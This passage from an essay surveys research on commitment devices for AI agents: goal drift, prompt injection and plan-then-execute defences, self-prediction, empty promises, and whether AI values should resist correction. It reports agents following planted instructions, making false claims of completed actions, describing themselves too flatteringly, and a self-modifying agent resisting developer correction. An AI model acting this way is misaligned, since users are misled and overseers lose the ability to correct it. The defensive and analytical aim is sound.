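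Researchers have also measured only slight impatience in models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use to measure how steeply people discount money. The models' discount parameter, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At k = 0.005, the 10 units in the running example would be worth 9.95 a day ahead, and an agent would choose the 6 only if k were above 0.67. The human k is also far too small to produce a lapse in this example, yet people do lapse, so answers about money are probably a poor guide to temptation in people and models alike.

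Some of these preferences are unstable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The model picked the larger sum about half of the time, depending largely on the order of the options, which shows confusion rather than patience. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones made the sensible choice at least 95 per cent of the time.

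Researchers can also shift these preferences deliberately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it processed a question. This multiplied the odds of a long-term rather than a short-term answer by about 3.4, and the opposite pattern favoured short-term answers. With a slightly stronger version of the pattern, the model's writing got worse. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt. They found that models designed to reason before answering chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future.

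Shifts like these are not lapses either, because an experimenter caused them by changing the model or its instructions. To find present bias in an agent, researchers would have to let it plan for a real choice and then face that choice immediately. Suppose it could earn 6 points by submitting a rough answer or 10 by working for another hour. To show present bias, it would have to plan to keep working, submit the rough answer as soon as it could, and still endorse the original plan when asked. None of these experiments tested for that pattern.

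### Drift during long tasks

Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's gradual departure from its instructions. One cause is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software around it may cut or summarise the earlier record and lose the line about $50. The agent then overspends like someone who has forgotten her budget. Even if the line survives, the text that accumulates after it may influence the agent more. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of drift, tested agents on records of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to pursue something else. They also became more likely to continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the record grew.

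Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news urged them to cut emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 to 1. For an agent that invested its whole budget, the score was the share of its money in the wrong companies. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, all from 2025, hardly did.

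The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. In a related test, the instructions switched the goal from emissions to profit partway through. Several models then put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the low-emission shares already in the portfolio.

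Some failures to pursue a known goal come from misread instructions rather than weakness of will. GPT-5-mini probably misread what the user wanted, since it drifted under a vaguer instruction but stopped drifting once the instruction stated that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal. The goal also came from the researchers, so these agents were not departing from plans of their own. Following the record can make an agent stick to a goal too long. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one.

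Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a gap between what a model knows and what it does within a single decision. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, writing out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a direction immediately, and separately asked it six questions about the current state of the grid.

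The model switched its preferred move six times on average before settling. In 161 of the switches examined, it went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six of its answers about the grid remained correct. Answers changed between right and wrong at only 14 of 682 switches. The model's preference could therefore get worse without any new mistake about its surroundings. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

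This experiment covers less than its title might suggest. Before every move, the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, so the results don't show drift over a long task. No reward was getting closer while it reasoned. The model was more like a person who knows the way home but takes a wrong turn than a smoker who lights up. Reasoning also helped overall, since the model's final moves matched its estimated beliefs and preferences better than the moves it made when forced to choose immediately.

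### Text that redirects the agent

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads. For example, an agent might say it will compare prices and buy nothing, then read a product page containing a hidden instruction to place an order. If it orders, it has lapsed, because it would still endorse the limit if shown what had happened.

Menon and colleagues tested a similar case. They told agents to maximise profit, then added a message from the user asking for lower emissions instead. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to the original instruction in every run, while the Gemini models and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the later message. But a user may be entitled to change the goal, so obeying such a message is less clearly a failure than obeying instructions on a stranger's web page.

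Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning, asserting that its second-favourite move was the right one. The model switched every time when it had given its favourite less than a 70 per cent chance, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when it had given its favourite at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only about 10 per cent of cases. An attacker can't normally write into the model's reasoning, so these figures probably overstate the danger from text on a web page.

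Planted text is more like the Sirens' song than like an immediate reward. The table pairs each kind of lapse with its closest human counterpart and lists what an agent would have to foresee to guard against it.

| Source of the lapse | What changes beforehand | Closest human case | What the agent would have to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference over time | The smaller reward becomes immediate | Present bias | That it will prefer the smaller reward |
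| Plan missing from the context | The software removes the plan | Forgetting a budget | That the task will outlast the record |
| Plan present but outweighed | Contrary actions and messages accumulate | Falling back into a routine | That its record will fill with poor examples |
| Planted text | A stranger adds an instruction | The Sirens' song, or a swindle | That it will read text from strangers |

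Only the first row describes present bias, and it has the weakest evidence in agents. In the other rows, the agent mainly has to predict its circumstances, as people do when they make if-then plans. Binding could still help. For example, a payment system could refuse any order above $50, whatever the model has read. But an agent needs some idea of how often it would lapse without a restriction to judge whether the restriction is worth its drawbacks.

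### Can models predict their own choices?

Predicting a choice is different from predicting success. A model that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of solving an equation is judging how hard the equation is. To foresee a lapse, it has to judge which of two things it will do when it can do either.

Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others did, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the ability came from special training, and that a model could get the answer by simulating itself, without monitoring its own processing. Simulation would be enough for binding, since a correct forecast is useful however the agent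 reached it. But simulation becomes harder when the choice comes late in a long task, because the model would have to imagine everything it will have read by then.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without such training. In one task, a model read an ethical dilemma and predicted, without reasoning first, which of two actions it would choose after reasoning. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. GPT-5.2's predictions also matched the choices it made after reasoning more closely than its immediate answers did, but this may not reflect self-knowledge. In another model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the dilemma, and Naphade and colleagues suggest that this prompted a more careful analysis. A more careful answer would be closer to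 the choice made after reasoning even if the model knew nothing about itself.

Other results are negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an experiment by Song and colleagues in which models had to predict their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They predicted it no better than they predicted another model's. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

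Refusals are closer to the limits that an agent might want to keep. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, which ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, and then made the same requests in a fresh conversation. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 80 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but responses to harmless and clearly dangerous requests are easy to predict. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 per cent.

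Like a naive person, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always erred by predicting that it would be stricter than it was. It predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, and did the reverse 3 times. GPT-5.2, however, erred about equally in both directions, and in 80 per cent of its errors it had reported the highest level of confidence.

The most thorough test is Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which measured how 12 versions of models from six laboratories behaved in nine evaluations, including how often a model lies under pressure, breaks a policy or abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared several ways of forecasting those rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts tracked a model's behaviour perfectly across situations, and 0 would mean they were no help.

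| Forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
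| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When models saw the exact questions, asking them about themselves worked no better than asking them about AI agents in general. The small gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. The models differed widely in when they broke policies, so they did have tendencies of their own to predict. But on those tests they saw only the opening of a long interaction, which made prediction hard. More capable models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

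Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. Fedyk's participants were similarly more realistic about other people than about themselves. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their habits with their behaviour in everyday tasks. When asked how they usually correct their mistakes, the models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4 per cent of answers, but they admitted mistakes this way 22.9 per cent of the time. The instructions had asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour.

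An agent would therefore do better to ask how capable agents usually behave in its situation than to ask what it would do itself. It could also consult a record of its past behaviour, but any advantage would come from the record rather than from special insight into itself. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's history to both that model and a different one acting as an outside analyst, the analyst made better forecasts (0.28 against 0.19).

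They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the skill did not carry over broadly to other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, which made their forecasts out of date because they partly described the models as they had been before training. In Ainslie's theory, by contrast, a forecast that changes the choice can help a person keep her rule.

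## What commitment devices exist for AI agents?

An agent that predicts its own behaviour badly can still keep to a plan if someone else makes the prediction. Circe warned Odysseus about the Sirens' song, and he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. The designer of an AI agent often both predicts how it will go wrong and builds in a limit that it did not ask for and cannot refuse. A restriction is self-binding only if the agent chooses it, so for each device it matters who predicts the lapse and who imposes the limit.

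### Promises that nothing will keep

An agent can make a promise just by writing a sentence, but most chatbots run only when a user writes to them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise of later action empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. If a chatbot has no scheduler, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty because no program will be running to send the reminder, but the user leaves expecting one.

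Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent, to four small open models. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed. Most of the failures were empty promises, and the rest were false claims to have done something, such as saving a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies, mainly because it told users what it couldn't do.

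The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, and the judging sometimes counted an honest refusal as an empty promise. Allowing for that error, the small models still failed at least 31.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the failure rate was 51.7 per cent on these, compared with 26.2 per cent on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

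To avoid making an empty promise, an agent has to foresee that it won't be running when the promise falls due. This prediction has nothing to do with temptation. Telling small models this fact in a few sentences cut their failure rate from 45.9 to 25 per cent. When the models had a scheduler, they sometimes promised a reminder without setting one, and similar sentences made no difference. Stricter instructions, which named the scheduler and forbade promises without it, reduced these failures by 4.4 percentage points. But they also increased the rate at which the models turned down reminders they could have set by 8.8 points.

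Without enforcement, a promise is a weak commitment device for an AI agent, because an agent that can keep a promise may still break it. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and others in which language models broke public promises when doing so benefited them.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

Planted instructions can redirect an agent only if it reads them before it decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called plan-then-execute, in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted data. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant with access to her calendar and email to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Suppose a stranger has sent her a meeting invitation containing a hidden instruction to forward her inbox to him. The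 agent has already chosen its actions by the time it reads the invitation, so the instruction can't make it forward the inbox.

1. The model reads only the user's request and writes a plan with two actions, reading today's calendar and sending an email to John Doe's address.
2. Ordinary software fixes this list, and from then on allows no other action.
3. The software fetches the calendar, including the stranger's invitation.
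4. The model writes the email. Even if it follows the hidden instruction, it can't forward the inbox, because that action is not on the list.

The stranger can still influence what the email to John Doe says, because the plan fixes the actions and the recipient but not the text.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further. One model writes a short program for the whole task without seeing the calendar, and a second model, which has no access to tools, turns the calendar entries into readable text. This is close to Homer's arrangement, with the second model as Odysseus, who hears the song but is tied to the mast, and the first as the rowers, who keep rowing because they can't hear it.

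These protections make agents less useful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, including Debenedetti's, in which such restrictions reduced completed tasks by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

A fixed plan also fails when circumstances change for innocent reasons. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that has to plot last week's sales from a billing service whose web address has changed since the plan was written. An agent that could revise its plan would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan keeps repeating the failed request. Likewise, an agent asked to repair a program can't plan the repairs until it has seen which tests fail. The plan could include alternatives for foreseeable errors,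 but nobody can list every error, and an attacker who can cause one could choose which alternative the agent follows.

Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions, so the benchmark probably understates this cost. In a broader comparison, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four sets of ordinary tasks, including simulated household chores and repairs to real software. Each model worked once with a fixed plan and once with a plan it revised after every step. Revising did better in seven of the twelve comparisons and the fixed plan did better in five, with no gap larger than about 11 percentage points. On software repairs, two of the three models did better with the fixed plan. Flexibility therefore seems to be worth less on some tasks than Xiang's examples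 suggest, perhaps because a model can make its plan worse by revising it.

### Plans kept outside the model

Nothing forces an agent to follow a plan written into its prompt. Oota and colleagues asked models to write a plan and then let them act freely with the plan in view. On three of the four sets of tasks, models carried out the planned steps in order in 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model. They followed longer plans less often. In the household simulation, models followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because two people who checked a sample of runs often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan.

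A separate program prevents this kind of departure if it holds the plan and decides what the model does next. In the same household simulation, Gemma-4-26B completed 52 per cent of its tasks when software carried out a fixed plan, compared with 15 per cent when the plan was only in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4 gained much less, rising from 48 to 56 per cent. The prompts contained several types of plan, so some of the difference may come from the type of plan rather than enforcement.

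Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested what happens when such a program is removed. His agent played puzzle games in which the language model could propose goals and experiments, but only a conventional program could turn them into a plan and store it. The agent never abandoned its plan when the plan store was in place (a score of 0), but without the store it departed from the plan at every step that counted (a score of 1).

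This result comes from one game with three runs in each condition, and one of the three runs without the store had no plan to measure against. The measure also makes a large effect likely. When the store was off, the program still worked out which plan it would have chosen but didn't show it to the model. A score of 1 therefore means that the model never happened to choose the same actions by itself, which differs from a person dropping a plan she has made. The agent also completed no level of any game in 52 runs, with or without the store, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping to the plan was useful.

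### Limits enforced by code

A limit enforced in code restricts what an agent may do without prescribing how it does the task. For example, a payment system's $50 cap holds even if the agent forgets it or adds up the prices incorrectly.

Somebody still has to choose the limit in advance, so the designer has to do the predicting instead of the agent. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that CaMeL applies to payments in AgentDojo, which roughly requires the recipient's details to come from the user and not from anything the agent has read. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details are in the email. But if she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule lets the agent look up the price online, where a planted page could inflate it. Xiang and colleagues would let agents request changes to their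 permissions as they work. A separate model would review each request without seeing any raw text from outside, and a person would decide the ambiguous cases. They argue for this design but don't test it.

Most agents today ask for approval before any action with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues argue that limits in code should reduce these interruptions, because the agent then has to ask only when an action would break a rule. They built an agent called Prudentia on an existing system that hides text from outside sources until the agent asks to read it. Once the agent has read such text, the system normally requires a person's approval for each consequential action. Prudentia takes these rules into account when it plans, so it can leave the text unread or ask the user to vouch for it first. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving each task.

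With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, while an agent that faced the same rules without being told about them completed 50.1 per cent. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the uninformed agent and needed roughly half as many approvals (19 in total, compared with 37). Prudentia foresees that reading the text will reduce its freedom, but it doesn't have to judge whether the text would mislead it.

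Permissions can also go out of date before an agent acts on them. For example, a user might approve a $48 order and then cancel her approval while the agent is filling in the form. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security warnings about three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did, and in the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. He proposes that the service carrying out the action, such as the payment system, should check at that moment that a current approval covers exactly that action.

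He also tested whether agents would notice changed approvals on their own, giving five models instructions that stated the rule about approvals. When the service notified them in time that an approval had changed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. When they got no alert, all five mostly went ahead without authority, even where they could have found the change by checking. The agents therefore needed either a reminder or a barrier in addition to the rule.

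### Commitments between agents

Some devices commit an agent in order to change what other agents do, as with Schelling's negotiators. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, let copies of GPT-4 propose contracts to each other in three games. Each contract had a fixed form, and the agents chose the size of the penalty for breaking it. An agent could still break a contract, but the game's code then transferred the penalty to the other players.

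In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, one player reasoned that keeping the agreement would bring it $20, while breaking it would bring $30 less a $15 penalty, or $15. Any penalty above $10 is enough to deter a breach, and a smaller one fails for the same reason as the fine of 0.3 in the running example. The agents understood this quickly, and average rewards tripled. In a game about contributing to a common fund, everyone contributed the full amount in 80 per cent of runs, but in one run a single agent refused the contract and the others followed its example.

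The third game was closest to a choice between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards. Agents picked apples from a shared orchard, where apples grow back faster if more remain nearby. When a contract penalized picking in sparse areas, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13, and each agent collected about a third more. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. Yan and colleagues ran each game only five or ten times, on a model that is now several generations old, so these results show mainly that simple contracts can work.

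Penalties need someone to enforce them, but Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that two programs can commit themselves without a penalty if each can read the other's code before they play. Suppose both players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate. A player who wants to cheat has to submit a different text, and the other program will then defect, so neither player gains by switching.

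The device works because a simple program runs exactly as written. Two agents built on language models could show each other their instructions, but Menon's and Gondil's experiments showed that instructions don't determine what a model will do. Such agents would probably have to rely on a payment system or other outside code that both can inspect.

### Who binds the agent?

The table lists each party's role in each device. The designer has a role in most of them, and in those where an agent decides to commit itself, something outside the agent has to enforce the commitment.

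| Device | Who has to foresee the problem | Who sets the terms | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to a user | The agent | The agent | Nothing, unless it uses a tool such as a scheduler |
| Plan fixed before reading | The designer | The agent, from the user's request | Software that allows only the planned actions |
| Plan stored outside the model | The designer | A program, from the model's proposals | The same program |
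| Limits and approvals in code | The designer | The designer or the user | The tool or service that carries out the action |
| Penalty contract between agents | The agents | The agents, within a fixed form | Code that transfers the penalty |

The plan-then-execute agent comes closest to Odysseus in one respect, since it writes the plan that later restricts it. But it doesn't choose to be restricted, and it would write the same plan if nothing enforced it. Prudentia makes a real choice about its later options when it decides whether to read a text, though the designer wrote the rules behind that choice. None of these agents predicted its own lapse and asked to be restricted. A designer could let agents do this, for instance with a tool for setting their own spending limits that only the user can raise. Given how poorly models predict themselves, such a tool might have the same problem as John's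 savings contracts, with agents choosing limits too weak to help them.

### When would an agent want to bind itself?

In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied an ideally rational agent whose way of discounting rewards may change as it ages. They identified which discount functions lead an agent to abandon its own plans. They also showed that an agent with an inconsistent function can still act rationally if it knows about the inconsistency, by treating its later selves as players in a game. This approach amounts to Strotz's consistent planning.

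Such an agent has a reason to restrict its successors whenever it can. In the running example, five days ahead, an agent with the hyperbolic curve would give up as much as 0.43 units of present value to have the 6 units removed. The argument applies only to agents that discount this way, and there is little evidence so far that today's agents do so when they act.

An agent that can rewrite itself faces a larger version of the problem, because its successor might have different goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) examines this case. Suppose an agent's goal gives it 10 units for a correct answer, and it finds that it can change the goal so that a blank page counts for 100. If it scores future events by whatever goal it will have at the time, it makes the change and submits blank pages. If it scores them by its present goal, it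 predicts that its altered successor would submit blank pages, which are worth nothing under that goal, so it leaves the goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. Such an agent needs no safeguard against rewriting itself, because it doesn't want to. But its current goal may be a bad one. The agent judges other people's proposed changes the same way, so if developers discover that the goal rewards the wrong answers and try to correct it, the agent will count the correction as a loss and have some reason to prevent it.

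### Binding and correction

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) uses Odysseus to argue that some of an AI system's values should be hard to change. Chang writes that a system should generally accept revision, but that refusing a request protects the system's purpose when the environment has predictably captured the person making it, as the Sirens capture Odysseus. Chang proposes a channel through which people can revise the system's rules and thresholds, while a few invariants stay protected against foreseeable capture.

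Such protection is desirable because an attacker may impersonate a developer, or a user may try to talk an agent out of a safety rule one small exception at a time. Even someone with formal authority may give an order the agent should not follow. In Chang's example, an employer is defrauding the public and forbids an employee to say so. A system that obeys anyone with the right credentials would help conceal the fraud.

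The comparison with Odysseus fails because he restricted only his own later choices. Closing an AI system's values to revision restricts the people who would have revised them, and they may have had no part in setting those values. Seip raised the same objection to Elster about constitutions, arguing that people use them to bind others. The objection is stronger for AI systems because their first values come from a training process that their designers don't fully control, so mistakes in those values are likely.

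Whether a lock is worthwhile depends on how often the attempted changes would be corrupt. Suppose a proper correction would gain 10 units and a corrupt change would lose 6. A lock that blocks both is worth having only if more than 62.5 per cent of the changes it blocks would be corrupt. A lock that let proper corrections through would be better, but it would need a way to tell them from corrupt changes. Chang's test checks whether the change has gone through the right procedure, whether those behind it are accountable, and whether there are signs of capture. He acknowledges that legitimate governance can be hard to identify, and he hasn't yet tested the scheme.

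If the system applies this test itself, it can treat any unwelcome correction as a sign that its developers have been captured. An agent that values its present goal, like the one in Everitt's analysis, has a motive to reach that conclusion. The Dutch psychiatric directives avoid a similar problem by leaving the judgement to an independent expert and a court.

Restricting an AI agent doesn't require restricting the people responsible for it. Fixed plans and spending limits can constrain the agent even if it reads planted text or later wants to depart from them, while the user or developer can still change them. Santos-Grueiro's check also keeps people in control, because withdrawing an approval takes effect immediately, even if the agent has already prepared the action. Requiring a waiting period and a second person's approval for changes to an agent's values would make it harder for an impostor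 or a single corrupt official to change them, and would only delay a proper correction.

These safeguards fail if everyone with the power to make revisions is corrupt, which is the case Chang worries about most. A system with good values that refused to change would then do better than one that obeyed. But from outside, a refusal based on good values looks much like one based on bad values. Until people can reliably check a system's values, it is safer to bind its actions and leave its values open to correction.
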